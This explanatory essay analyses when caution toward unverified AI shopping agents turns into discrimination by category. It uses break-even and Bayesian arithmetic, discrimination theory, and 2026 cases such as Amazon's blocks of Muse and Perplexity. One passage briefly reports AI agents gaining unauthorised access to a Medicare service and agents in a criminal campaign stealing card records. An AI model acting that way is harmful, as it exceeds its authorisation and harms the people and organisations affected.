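# Caution toward unverified AI agents, and when it becomes discrimination by category

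## What a decision about an unknown counterpart can rest on

People and companies often deal with strangers, and they protect themselves by asking for proof, money up front or a reference. Some of these strangers are now AI agents, programs that shop, book or negotiate on someone's behalf. Those dealing with an agent often cannot tell who sent it or whether it will keep an agreement, so some caution makes sense. But caution can become worse treatment of a whole category, as when a seller turns a buyer away for being an AI, regardless of what else the seller knows about it. AI agents also screen people, and an agent could treat a person worse for being human. Economists and philosophers developed much of the relevant theory for human groups, decades before there were AI agents.

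For example, a company sells office furniture online and lets customers pay thirty days after delivery. The software agent that handles its orders receives one for $1,000 worth of chairs from a buyer the company has never dealt with. The buyer may be a person using the website or an AI agent acting for one. The company makes $200 if the buyer pays and loses the $800 that the chairs cost if the buyer never does.

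The seller's agent might know several things about its counterpart, meaning the party it is dealing with:

- a category label, which is the information that the buyer is an AI, a human or a particular model, and nothing more
- a credential, which is a checkable statement by a third party about who the buyer is, whom it acts for or what it may do (a bank's confirmation of a spending limit, say)
- a track record, which is evidence of how this same buyer behaved in earlier dealings
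- conduct during the deal, such as whether the buyer's answers fit together or whether the delivery address changes at the last minute

An unverified agent is a person or program with neither a credential nor a track record. A seller can judge an unverified buyer only by the buyer's label and conduct.

The seller's agent can refuse the order, ask for proof, ask for a deposit, limit the amount, or accept. Refusing is safest for the seller but hardest on an honest buyer, who doesn't get the chairs and may never learn why.

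### Agents, principals and base rates

The word "agent" has two meanings, and an AI shopping agent usually fits both. In law and economics, an agent is anyone who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. In computing, an AI agent is a program that takes a goal and carries out the steps by itself.

The distinction matters for the chairs because the principal is the one who owes the money. The order can go wrong in two quite different ways. The principal may be unable or unwilling to pay, or the agent may have ordered something the principal never wanted, in which case the principal will dispute the bill. The news that an AI placed the order bears mainly on the risk of an unauthorised purchase. It bears much less on the risk of insolvency: a bankrupt firm is just as bankrupt when its purchasing manager fills in the form by hand. (Purchasing managers also sometimes buy things they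 shouldn't.)

A base rate is the share of a category that behaves in a given way. If ten in every hundred first-time credit customers fail to pay, their base rate of default is 10%. But the same buyer belongs to many categories, such as first-time customers, customers who order chairs, and customers who send an AI, and the seller has to choose which one to use. Each may have a different base rate, and the seller may have too few past orders from a new category to estimate its rate.

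### How evidence moves the estimate

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a base rate with evidence about the individual. It is simplest in odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% chance of default is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence turns up among buyers who default, divided by how often it turns up among buyers who pay.

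Suppose the buyer asks to change the delivery address after the seller has approved the credit, and that 20% of defaulting buyers do this compared with 5% of paying buyers. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds of default rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. If the buyer then produces a bank's confirmation of funds, which is four times as common among payers as among defaulters, the ratio for that evidence is one quarter and the odds return to 1:9. Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent among defaulters and also among payers. If people who redirect deliveries also tend to forge bank letters, the letter deserves less weight.

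The label "placed by an AI" can enter the same calculation in either of two ways. The seller can start from the base rate for AI-placed orders, or start from the base rate for all orders and treat the label as evidence with its own likelihood ratio. Doing both would count the label twice. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the estimate, even if it looks impressive.

The decision depends on the stakes as well as the probability of default. With $200 to gain and $800 to lose, the seller breaks even when the chance of default is 20%. At 10% it makes $100 on the average order, and at 31% it loses about $108. A $400 deposit halves the loss from a default and raises the break-even point to one in three, so the seller would make about $15 on average even from the buyer with the suspicious address change. An order a quarter of the size reduces both the gain and the loss to a quarter.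 The seller still loses money on average at 31%, but only about $27, and it finds out whether this buyer pays.

Conduct can be good evidence about strangers. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) tested how well the traces people leave by visiting or registering on a website predict default. Their data came from a German online shop that, as the company Prove described it, sells furniture and lets customers pay later. Across more than 250,000 observations, simple, easily accessible variables were at least as informative about default as credit bureau scores. They worked about as well for customers who had no credit score, so a seller with no file on a customer need not rely only on a group average. However, the data predate AI shopping agents. A program that browses for its principal may leave quite different traces, and a seller would have to check again which of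 them predict anything.

### Two senses of "discrimination"

In its neutral sense, to discriminate is to tell things apart. Berg and colleagues use this sense when they write of the "discriminatory power" of their variables, meaning how well the variables separate customers who will pay from customers who won't. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman calls discrimination in this sense ubiquitous. Her example of a distinction that seems harmless is between people who have passed the bar exam and people who have not. The furniture seller discriminates in this sense whenever it treats two orders differently because of something about the buyer.

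In the other sense, calling a distinction discrimination is an accusation that it wrongs somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Discrimination* gives a neutral, generic definition, under which discriminating against someone means disadvantaging them because of some trait they have. If any trait may count, then asking a buyer for a deposit because they have no payment history is discrimination, though few people would call it wrong.

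Philosophers disagree about what makes treating people differently wrongful. Whether people control the trait in question does not settle it. Hellman writes that race may seem different from bar passage because a person has no control over her race and a good deal over whether she passes the exam. But people can change their religion or marital status, and holding those against someone can still be discrimination, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Control is also hard to use as a test for AI agents, because an agent placing an order cannot choose to be human, but its principal could have placed the order in person.

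Another dispute is whether the definition of discrimination should include moral criteria. For the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, an act counts as discrimination only if it belongs to a widespread pattern of similar acts and this makes it harmful or disrespectful. Meeting his definition is therefore a good but fallible sign of wrongdoing. Benjamin Eidelson keeps the definition and the moral inquiry strictly separate because he worries that moral judgments will otherwise enter the definition unexamined. Eidelson's approach looks safer for AI counterparts. People have few settled intuitions about refusing to deal with a program, and a definition tailored to familiar human cases could settle the question before anyone had argued it.

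The generic definition also applies regardless of which party has more power. A customer who refuses to buy from a shop because of the owner's religion disadvantages the owner, even though the customer is normally the weaker party. The definition can also cover a person who won't buy from the furniture company because software runs its order desk, if the company is worse off as a result. It likewise covers a software agent that gives human buyers worse credit terms because they are human.

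Economists tend to use a narrower definition. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, describes discrimination as different treatment of "ostensibly 'equal' agents" (people or firms in a market) based solely on their observable identities. She adds that one often has to specify in what way they are equal. This is difficult with the chairs, because two buyers can look identical on the order form but differ in their chance of paying, or look very different and be equally likely to pay.

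### Dislike and group averages

Economists traditionally give two explanations of why someone would treat equals differently. The older one is taste-based discrimination, which means treating a category worse from dislike, whatever the expected outcome of dealing with it. Gary Becker developed it in his doctoral thesis and a 1957 book, *The Economics of Discrimination*. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), he recalled that economists had usually assumed that employers care only about productivity and customers only about the quality of what they buy. He dropped that assumption and added "discrimination coefficients", which capture how much someone's race, sex or other characteristics affect other people's willingness to deal with them. For example, a customer might prefer not to deal with a black car salesman. In a 1993 remark quoted by the National Science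 and Technology Medals Foundation, Becker pointed out that an employer who passes over an equally productive and cheaper black worker is losing money. A furniture seller with a distaste for AI buyers would also lose money if it turned down an order worth $100 on average to avoid dealing with a program.

Statistical discrimination means using a category's average to judge an individual about whom information is incomplete. It doesn't require dislike. Edmund Phelps (in 1972) and Kenneth Arrow (in 1973) arrived at the idea independently. Phelps compared it to a traveller in a strange town who makes it a rule never to eat at the hotel. The hotel would sometimes have served the better dinner, but the rule is still rational if the traveller believes the hotel is worse at least half the time and if finding out about each restaurant would take too much time or money. Phelps argued that an employer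 with no prejudice can use race or sex in the same way, in place of facts about an applicant that would be expensive to gather. His argument depends on that expense as much as on the average, so a seller that can check a buyer's credential in a second has a much weaker excuse for relying on the label. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the belief about the average is true or that it had an innocent origin. Becker noted in his lecture that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling.

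A single refusal looks the same from the outside whether the seller is going by the average AI buyer or dislikes dealing with AI. If solid proof arrives that this particular buyer will pay, a seller who was going by the average no longer has a reason to refuse, while one who dislikes dealing with AI still does and may go on refusing at a loss. Many real decisions probably mix the two motives, and a seller may not know which it is acting on.

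### Why the question has become practical

Stacker's *The rise of agent-to-agent commerce* (2026) reports that some requests to online stores now come from AI agents acting for human customers. EconoTimes's *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (October 2026) reports that the e-commerce company Shopify has added a way for such agents to search its catalogue and prepare a purchase for the buyer to approve. The approval helps with one of the two risks in the chair example, since a human has agreed to the purchase, but it doesn't show that this human can pay a bill in thirty days. Checkout also requires no sign-in, so an order may arrive without a known customer's saved details.

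Shoppers are wary of AI agents too, including their own. In *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over*, Sandle (2026) reported European research in which consumers seemed comfortable taking advice from AI, but most were not ready to let an agent control their money. Retailers disagree about how much access to give agents, and Amazon blocks outside ones, according to *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026).

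Some of the old evidence about strangers has lost its value. A careful, specific letter used to suggest a serious counterpart, because it took time to write and someone sending hundreds would not make the effort. Language models can now write such letters at almost no cost. When honest and dishonest buyers can produce the letter equally easily, its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule moves towards 1.

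*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the online labour platform Freelancer.com after it gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Access to the tool made letters fit the job posts more closely, but the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a callback from the employer immediately fell by 52%. The drop was larger among experienced employers. This measures how employers reacted to the letters, which is not quite the same as how much the letters still revealed about ability, and some of the correlation remained. Employers turned instead to workers' job histories, which are a form of track record. Relying on track records disadvantages anyone who doesn't have one yet, such as a first-time buyer or a newly launched AI agent.

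## Telling risk-based caution from treatment by category

A seller that turns away an AI agent may be protecting itself, or it may just not want AI agents as customers. People who argue about such cases often confuse the seller's motive with the basis for its decision. The seller may want to avoid a loss from a deal that goes wrong, such as an unpaid bill or a purchase that nobody authorised, or it may act out of dislike or for its own advantage. In either case, it may base its decision on evidence about this buyer or on the category label. The two motives and two bases combine in four ways, and the table gives an example of each for the furniture seller.

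| | Depends on evidence about the individual | Depends on the category label |
|---|---|---|
| Aims to avoid a loss | Individual risk assessment: the seller asks for a deposit because the buyer changed the delivery address | Statistical discrimination: the seller refuses AI buyers because it believes they default more often |
| Acts from dislike or for advantage | Grudge or self-interest: the seller turns away a buyer who once left a bad review | Taste-based discrimination or commercial exclusion: the seller refuses AI buyers because it dislikes them or because they ignore its advertisements |

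Risk-based caution is protective treatment that is meant to reduce expected loss and changes when evidence about the individual changes. Category-based treatment differs by label even when the other evidence is the same. The two overlap in statistical discrimination, which is meant to reduce expected loss and also depends on the label.

Suppose that 10% of first-time human buyers and 31% of first-time AI buyers default on their orders from a furniture seller, which breaks even at a default rate of 20%. If the seller knows nothing else about the buyer, it accepts an order from a human and refuses the same order from an AI. This policy treats buyers by category, but it is also risk-based caution if the seller takes account of evidence about the individual buyer. For example, if a bank's confirmation of funds divides the AI buyer's odds of default by four, its risk falls to about 10% and the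 seller accepts the order. A seller that refused to read the confirmation would be rejecting the buyer only because it is an AI.

Dislike and advantage share a row because neither has to do with the deal going wrong. Becker's prejudiced employer loses money through his prejudice, while a website that keeps agents out so that people will look at its advertisements may make money by doing so. Lost advertising income is a real loss, but an agent that skips the advertisements has broken no promise. Proof of the agent's honesty wouldn't bring the income back, though charging it a fee could.

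### The matched-pair test: change only the label

Three tests help place a real decision in the table. In a matched-pair test, a tester presents two counterparts that differ only in their label and compares how the seller treats them. For the chairs, the tester would send two orders from similar companies with the same payment history and the same kind of address, and mark one as placed by an AI. The tester needs many pairs, because the seller may have run out of chairs between any two orders. Fair-housing groups in the United States have long sent pairs of testers to landlords this way. A supplier could also use the test to find out whether a company's AI purchasing agent offers worse terms to humans.

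A difference in treatment shows that the label matters, but not whether the seller is going by averages or dislikes AI buyers.

It's also hard to hold the evidence fixed, because the same document can be worth less from one category than from another. Suppose a human buyer and an AI buyer each have a 31% chance of default, and each produces the same bank letter. For the human the letter brings the risk down to 10%, as before. If forged letters are more common among AI buyers, the letter might cut their odds by only a quarter, which leaves the risk at 25%. The seller would then accept the human and refuse the AI without disliking anybody. (It would still need some reason to think that forgeries are more common.)

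Sometimes the label and the conduct can't be separated. An agent that shops in a customer's account has to use someone else's login, while an ordinary shopper uses her own. A tester can compare the agent with a human who also logs in to someone else's account, but that human is no longer an ordinary shopper.

### The evidence test: find out what would change the decision

The evidence test is to ask whether anything the buyer could supply would change how the seller treats it. It is best to ask the seller before there is a particular buyer to make excuses about. A seller worried about unpaid bills should be able to name something that would resolve that worry, such as a bank guarantee or payment up front. If the seller can't name anything, it probably has another reason for the treatment.

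The word "probably" is needed because checking costs money. A shop that makes $2 on a lamp can't afford to spend $10 checking the buyer's references, so it may ignore good evidence purely to avoid a loss. Phelps's traveller, who never eats at the hotel, is in a similar position. A seller can also cheat on this test by naming a proof that nobody can get.

A deposit protects the seller because a buyer who defaults forfeits it. A flat access fee doesn't screen out dishonest agents, since they can pay it as easily as honest ones. If paying the fee is enough to gain access, the seller probably wasn't excluding agents because of what they might do once admitted.

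### The stranger test: compare the demands on others

To apply the stranger test to a demand for proof, one checks whether an equally unknown counterpart of another category faces the same demand. If human and AI buyers default equally often and the furniture seller asks only the AI buyers for a bank letter, the seller is basing the demand on the label. The same goes for an AI purchasing agent that accepts quotes from unknown AI suppliers but requires three references from an unknown human supplier. One can also compare two companies' agents, or an agent and a human assistant who has the customer's password.

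"Equally unknown" is a hard condition to meet. A person browsing a website leaves traces of the kind that Berg and colleagues found useful for predicting default, so the seller may already know more about the human it didn't question than about the agent it did. The stakes may also differ, because an agent can place a thousand orders overnight and a person usually can't. That would justify asking more of the agent even if each order were equally risky, but it is a better reason to cap the number of orders than to refuse the first one.

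### Rules that treat everyone alike and still exclude

A rule can pass the matched-pair test and still shut out a whole category. Suppose the furniture seller requires every buyer to show their face and passport on camera. Any two buyers who do so get the same answer whatever their label, but an AI agent can't comply because it has no passport or face. Such a rule can also exclude humans. If the seller accepts only orders with a digital signature from approved agent software, a person filling in the form by hand can't comply.

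American law calls this kind of problem disparate impact. The leading case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court decision. A North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better-paid jobs. The requirements applied to everyone, but at the 1960 census 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its black men. The company couldn't show that the requirements were related to doing the jobs well, and white employees who had never met them were already doing those jobs satisfactorily. The Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", even if the employer doesn't intend to discriminate.

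Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. A worker first shows that a practice harms one protected group much more than others. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business. Even if the employer does, the worker can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less effect on the group and that the employer refuses to adopt. President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give these cases low priority, but the order didn't repeal the statute.

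AI agents are not a protected group, although a ban on agents may most affect people who use one because of a disability. Employment law's way of examining a rule can still be used here. The passport check shows that a human is present, which has little to do with whether anyone will pay for the chairs. A bank's confirmation of funds bears directly on payment, and an agent can forward one as easily as a person can. A seller that insists on the passport therefore excludes more buyers and learns less about whether they will pay.

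The bank letter could also have a disparate impact, for example if 90% of solvent human buyers could get one but only 30% of solvent AI buyers could. The seller would have a decent defence, because the letter does predict payment, but the seller would still have to explain why it won't take a deposit instead.

### Banks and the customer's password

Real cases come from the autumn of 2026, when a number of websites blocked AI agents. In September, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, book travel and complete purchases for its user. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) excerpts a 17 October report by The Verge, a technology news site. Users of Muse, xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and the agent of a company called Instinct had found that major websites stopped their agents from carrying out tasks. The sites included banks, shops and an airline, and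 their reasons differed considerably.

The banks have the clearest case. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, reports that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors in October that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. He called such access too risky for clients and for the bank. A spokesperson described the policy more narrowly. The bank turns away agents that have obtained a customer's banking credentials, but it supports data sharing that the customer authorises through open-banking providers, which are companies that pass on account data with the customer's permission. (Muse uses one of them, Plaid, to read balances and transactions.)

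InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026) reports that the bank's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, gave a more specific reason. He considers it unsafe that some agents log in with shared credentials and read information off the screen to transfer money. He also warned that customers who hand over their credentials may be liable for what the agent does with them.

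The brokerage Charles Schwab is also blocking agents that try to log in on clients' behalf, according to *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026). But *划清界限* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that outside models can still look up balances and research through a dedicated server, though they can't move money. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that neither the bank nor the customer controls a third-party agent, and that nobody can say who is responsible when something goes wrong. Bank of America similarly bans transfers by agents.

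The banks' login rules do well in the stranger test. Banks commonly tell customers not to share their passwords with anyone, so a man who logs in with his aunt's password is also breaking the rules, though he is harder to catch than an AI. At both JPMorgan and Schwab, an AI can also get account data without the customer's password, so being an AI doesn't by itself rule out access to a balance.

The label "agent" matters more for money transfers. A Schwab customer can make a transfer by hand, but her agent can't make the same transfer, however exact her instructions are. Wurster's reason is still expected loss. Even if agents make no more mistakes than people do, each mistake costs the bank more if the bank may have to cover it. An agent can't remove that reason by behaving well, but its maker could by accepting liability in a contract. If a solvent company did that and Schwab kept the ban,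 its stated reason would no longer explain the ban.

Hong connects the banks' caution with recent incidents, including one in which agents gained unauthorised access to a public Medicare statistics service. In another, according to a Cloud Security Alliance research note, three AI agents in a criminal campaign allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. These incidents show that agents can do serious damage, but not how often an assistant working for a willing customer sends money to the wrong place, which a bank would need to know.

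A rule narrower than a full ban is possible, at least for investments. The German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August. Customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants couldn't make payments or withdraw money. These limits protect against the most obvious theft while keeping the assistants useful. A bank that bars agents from acting on accounts should therefore be able to explain what the wider ban adds.

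### Amazon and Muse

Amazon's case is more mixed. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon first asked Meta to remove Amazon.com from Muse altogether. Meta declined, and in September Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on the site over security, privacy and transparency. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports Amazon's complaint that Muse captures customers' credentials and shops without disclosing that it is an agent or which company runs it. Meta had said at the launch that Muse runs on a secure machine in Meta's cloud and that the AI never sees the stored passwords. These statements may be compatible, since Meta's systems could hold a password that the model can't read, but Amazon might reasonably object whether or not the model can read it.

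Meta could address the complaint about disclosure. Hong reports that Meta and Sierra, an AI customer service company, are developing a protocol called Poppy that personal agents would use to identify themselves to companies. If Amazon admitted Muse once it identified itself, that would be strong evidence that the lack of disclosure had been the problem.

Openness may not be enough for an agent to be allowed to use Amazon. An Amazon spokesman told Forbes that agents should operate openly and "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". An agent can meet the first demand by identifying itself, but no evidence can meet the second, because Amazon is claiming a right to refuse for any reason. A shop may well have that right, but using it isn't the same as being cautious. Users have reported that Grok, Dots and Instinct's agent can't use Amazon either, so the refusals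 go beyond one badly behaved agent.

Several observers think the real reason is money. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, writes that retailers like Amazon want to keep control of human attention, which they can sell to advertisers and use to pitch add-on purchases. TechSpot notes that Amazon took in $68 billion from advertising last year, around 10% of its revenue.

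In *No Shirt, No Shoes, No Service for Bots* (2026), the investor Tomasz Tunguz says that Amazon and United Airlines block agents at checkout because advertisements and extras such as seat upgrades, trip insurance and warranties bring in 12% to 20% of revenue and 100% to 127% of operating profit. The 127% figure needs some care, because a share above 100% must mean either that the rest of the business loses money or that the calculation omits some costs of selling the extras.

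Blocking also has a cost. Suppose the furniture website earns $200 from an AI agent's order, and an extra $30 from advertisements and add-ons when a person places the order. Leaving defaults aside, blocking agents pays only if at least 87% of the blocked customers come back and order by hand. Most shops couldn't count on that, but Amazon may be able to. PYMNTS reports that 59.7% of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases were still completed on Amazon's own website. Amazon is also building its own agents. Its Buy for Me feature already buys other brands' products on those brands' sites, according to InternetUA.

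None of this proves Amazon's motive. A company can block an agent out of both a real security worry and commercial interest. But Amazon asked Meta to leave when it could have told Meta what Muse must do to stay, which counts against a purely protective motive. The block was still in place in November, when Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) named Amazon among the sites that keep agents out.

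### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has also gone to court to keep out an agent. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out that order.

*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the decision depended on the meaning of "access". Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation. But Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the shopper's machine. Its assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back. Perplexity's servers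 never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

If the agent is a tool, then refusing the agent means refusing a customer because of the tool she uses. Comparing the same customer, with the same account and card, ordering once by hand and once through Comet is therefore a better test than comparing an AI with an unrelated human. Her ability to pay is identical. Only the risks that come from the tool differ, such as an order she didn't want or a leak of her data, so only those risks can justify treating the two orders differently. Meta made a similar point about Muse in response to the blocks, saying that a site that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it (Neely, 2026, *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents*, The Verge).

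The ruling is narrower than that argument. It decided who accesses a computer under two hacking statutes, and Amazon can still set conditions in its terms of service. It also doesn't clearly protect Muse, which runs in Meta's cloud rather than on the shopper's machine. But the court did say that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

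Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then went back to court with a new allegation, that Perplexity had told the Ninth Circuit something its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 21 September 2026). If the allegation is about how Comet works and proves true, it could matter a great deal, because the ruling rests on a description of where the screenshots and instructions go. The main dispute was still open in early November.

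### Paid access and partial access

The review site Yelp told the news site TechCrunch that it admits only AI agents that pay for its data licensing programme. Neely suggests that this may be "a price list, not a principle", and the evidence test supports him, because admission depends on whether an agent's maker has paid and not on how careful the agent is. The contract may improve safety a little, because Yelp knows whom to complain to. But Yelp's reviews are its product, and charging companies to use them through software is ordinary business, so it would be misleading to describe the rule as either caution or prejudice.

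Delta Air Lines is harder to classify. The Verge reported that Delta was preventing agents from booking tickets. InternetUA, drawing on TechCrunch, was more cautious. It reported that Delta said it has no integration for booking through outside agents, and that Delta didn't confirm deliberately blocking any particular one. Not building an integration is different from blocking agents, though the difference may not matter to a customer whose agent can't book a flight. Airlines earn money from extras, as Tunguz argues about United, and that could be a motive, but without a stated reason from Delta there is little to test.

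A shop can let agents in and still limit what they do, as Shopify does with its buyer-approved checkout. Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy have agreed to let Muse shop on their sites. According to PYMNTS, the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while the fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. When a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. Walmart can then check the order and offer extras, and the shopper still gets to use an agent. This shows that a large retailer can find an arrangement short of refusal, though Amazon's security worries may still be justified, since Walmart may simply accept more risk or have negotiated better safeguards.

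### Accidental blocks

Some agents fail to get through even when a shop wants them. Muse ran into checks on Walmart's site, although Walmart is one of Meta's partners. InternetUA reports that Walmart asks visitors to confirm they are human, and that the company said it hadn't created these checks to block AI assistants. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, distinguishes agents that websites block by hand from those their systems misclassify as scrapers, programs that copy a site's content in bulk. Such errors may well become more common. Tunguz reports that traffic from AI agents grew eightfold between August and October 2026 and that bots of all kinds reached 54% of web traffic.

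From the outside, an accidental block can look like a deliberate one. Users told The Verge that Cars.com and Amtrak had stopped working with their agents, but either a new company policy or a security software update would explain that. A notice that mentions AI agents, like the one Muse's users see on Amazon, suggests that the block is deliberate, while a puzzle shown to all visitors does not. The best evidence is probably how the company responds when told about the problem. If it knows that its system is blocking customers' assistants and doesn't change it, the block is no longer accidental.

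Accidental blocks can still be category-based treatment. A check that requires visitors to prove they aren't robots tests only for the category label, and an honest agent can't pass it. The site's owner may have meant to stop only scrapers and fraudsters, which puts the check in the same cell of the table as statistical discrimination, because it is meant to prevent losses but relies on the label. The category is also very broad, since it includes both programs that steal card numbers and programs that make legitimate purchases for someone.

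Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a new identifier lets sites act against a single account behind a shared agent, so they can block one abusive customer without blocking the agent's other users.

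## When a group average is rational evidence

A seller that judges buyers by the average for their category acts rationally only if the average is roughly right and better evidence about the individual would cost more than it is worth. The seller must know how much risk it can accept before it can check either condition.

### The break-even rule

The 20% break-even point for the chairs comes from a general rule. Call the gain from a reliable counterpart G, the loss from an unreliable one L, and the probability that the counterpart is unreliable p. Dealing then brings in, on average,

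(1 − p) × G − p × L

and refusing brings in nothing. Dealing is at least as good as refusing when

p ≤ G / (G + L)

For the chairs, that is 200/(200 + 800).

The limit is much lower for goods with a thin margin. Say the same seller gets a credit order for $2,000 worth of computer monitors, which cost it $1,900. (All the numbers in this example, including the default rates, are invented.) The seller gains $100 if the buyer pays and loses $1,900 if the buyer doesn't, so one default cancels the profit on nineteen good orders. In hundreds of dollars, G is 1 and L is 19, so the limit is 1/20, or 5%.

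Suppose 2% of first-time human buyers and 10% of first-time AI buyers default. The seller makes $60 on the average human order and loses $100 on the average AI order. If it knows nothing else about the buyers and can't offer other terms, it should accept the human and refuse the AI, even though nine in ten of the AI buyers it refuses would have paid. If the order were for chairs, it should accept both, since 10% is below the 20% threshold. The same two averages can therefore justify treating human and AI buyers differently for one product but not for another.

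The same rule applies when humans are the riskier group. If 10% of unknown human suppliers and 2% of unknown AI suppliers failed to deliver, a factory's AI purchasing agent facing these stakes should refuse the human suppliers.

Evidence about the individual can quickly make the difference between the groups irrelevant. If both buyers have a payment record that is twenty times as likely to come from a reliable buyer as from an unreliable one, the human's odds of default fall from 2:98 to 0.1:98, or about 0.1%, and the AI buyer's fall from 10:90 to 0.5:90, or about 0.55%. The AI buyer is still more than five times as risky, but both are far below 5%, so the seller should accept both. A much weaker record would have been enough. The AI buyer's odds only need to fall from 1:9 to 1:19, which takes evidence a little more than twice as common among reliable buyers as among unreliable ones.

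### Deposits, insurance and smaller orders

The seller can also raise the limit by reducing the loss from a default. If the AI buyer with no record pays a $1,000 deposit, a default costs the seller $900 and the limit rises to $100/($100 + $900), or 10%. That equals the base rate for AI buyers, so the order is just acceptable, and a slightly larger deposit would leave the seller a profit. A deposit works even if the seller learns nothing about the buyer, but it inconveniences honest buyers, and some will shop elsewhere.

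Insurance has a similar effect. PayPal says it evaluates Seller Protection claims on the transaction itself, whether a person or an AI started the purchase. A seller with this cover has less to lose from a bad order, and so less reason to care whether an AI placed it. The seller must still meet PayPal's conditions, such as proof of delivery, and PayPal must now estimate the risk it has taken on.

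Selling fewer monitors shrinks G and L in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the limit, but a small order can serve as a trial. A $200 trial order from an AI buyer with no record loses the seller $10 on average. If every unreliable buyer defaults on the trial, everyone who pays is reliable, and one later full-size order more than makes up for the loss. But a fraudster may pay for a small order to qualify for a large one. If half of the unreliable AI buyers do this, 5 of every 95 who pay are still unreliable, or 5.3%, which is just over the limit for accepting the larger order.

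### How much weight a signal deserves

The monitor buyers either pay or don't. Often the thing a decision-maker wants to know is a matter of degree, and the evidence is an imperfect score. Phelps modelled this case in his 1972 article. An employer sees an applicant's test score, which equals the applicant's true skill plus a random error, and wants the best estimate of the skill. That estimate is

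estimate = weight × signal + (1 − weight) × group mean

The signal here is the test score. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) sets the weight on the score equal to the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. This is the variance (a measure of spread) of true skill in the group, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the test's error. The weight is 1 for a perfect test, so the employer can ignore the group, and 0 for a worthless test, so everyone is assigned the group mean. The weight is also low when members of a group have similar skill, because most of the variation in their scores is then error.

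Phelps mostly assumed that the groups had different averages. Aigner and Cain considered the case where the averages are equal but the test is less accurate for one group. Suppose two groups of buyers both average 60 on a scale of reliability, and one buyer from each group scores 90. If the estimate gives the buyer's score a weight of 0.8 and the group average the remaining 0.2, it comes to 84. If the score's weight is only 0.4 because the test is less accurate, the estimate is 72. The high-scoring buyer in the second group loses 12 points, though the groups are equally reliable on average and nobody dislikes either of them. Low-scoring members of that group gain, since a score of 30 becomes an estimate of 48 instead of 36.

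These gains and losses cancel out. An employer who pays each worker a wage equal to their estimated skill pays both groups the same on average, so Aigner and Cain denied that Phelps had described economic discrimination. But many decisions are yes or no. If the true reliability of buyers has a variance of 100 in both groups and a seller gives credit only to buyers with an estimate of at least 70, about 13% of the easier-to-read group qualify and about 6% of the harder-to-read group. With a cut-off of 50, about 87% of the easier-to-read group qualify and about 94% of the harder-to-read group. Being hard to read therefore hurts a group when the seller would refuse an average stranger and helps it when the seller would accept one.

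Aigner and Cain also showed that an employer who dislikes uncertainty will pay a group less if its members' ability is harder to assess. They doubted that this could explain the pay gaps between black and white workers with the same schooling, which they put at perhaps 10 to 30%. They reasoned that large firms can absorb the occasional bad hire, and that a big pay penalty for being hard to assess should lead somebody to develop a better test.

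### Whether AI buyers are harder to read

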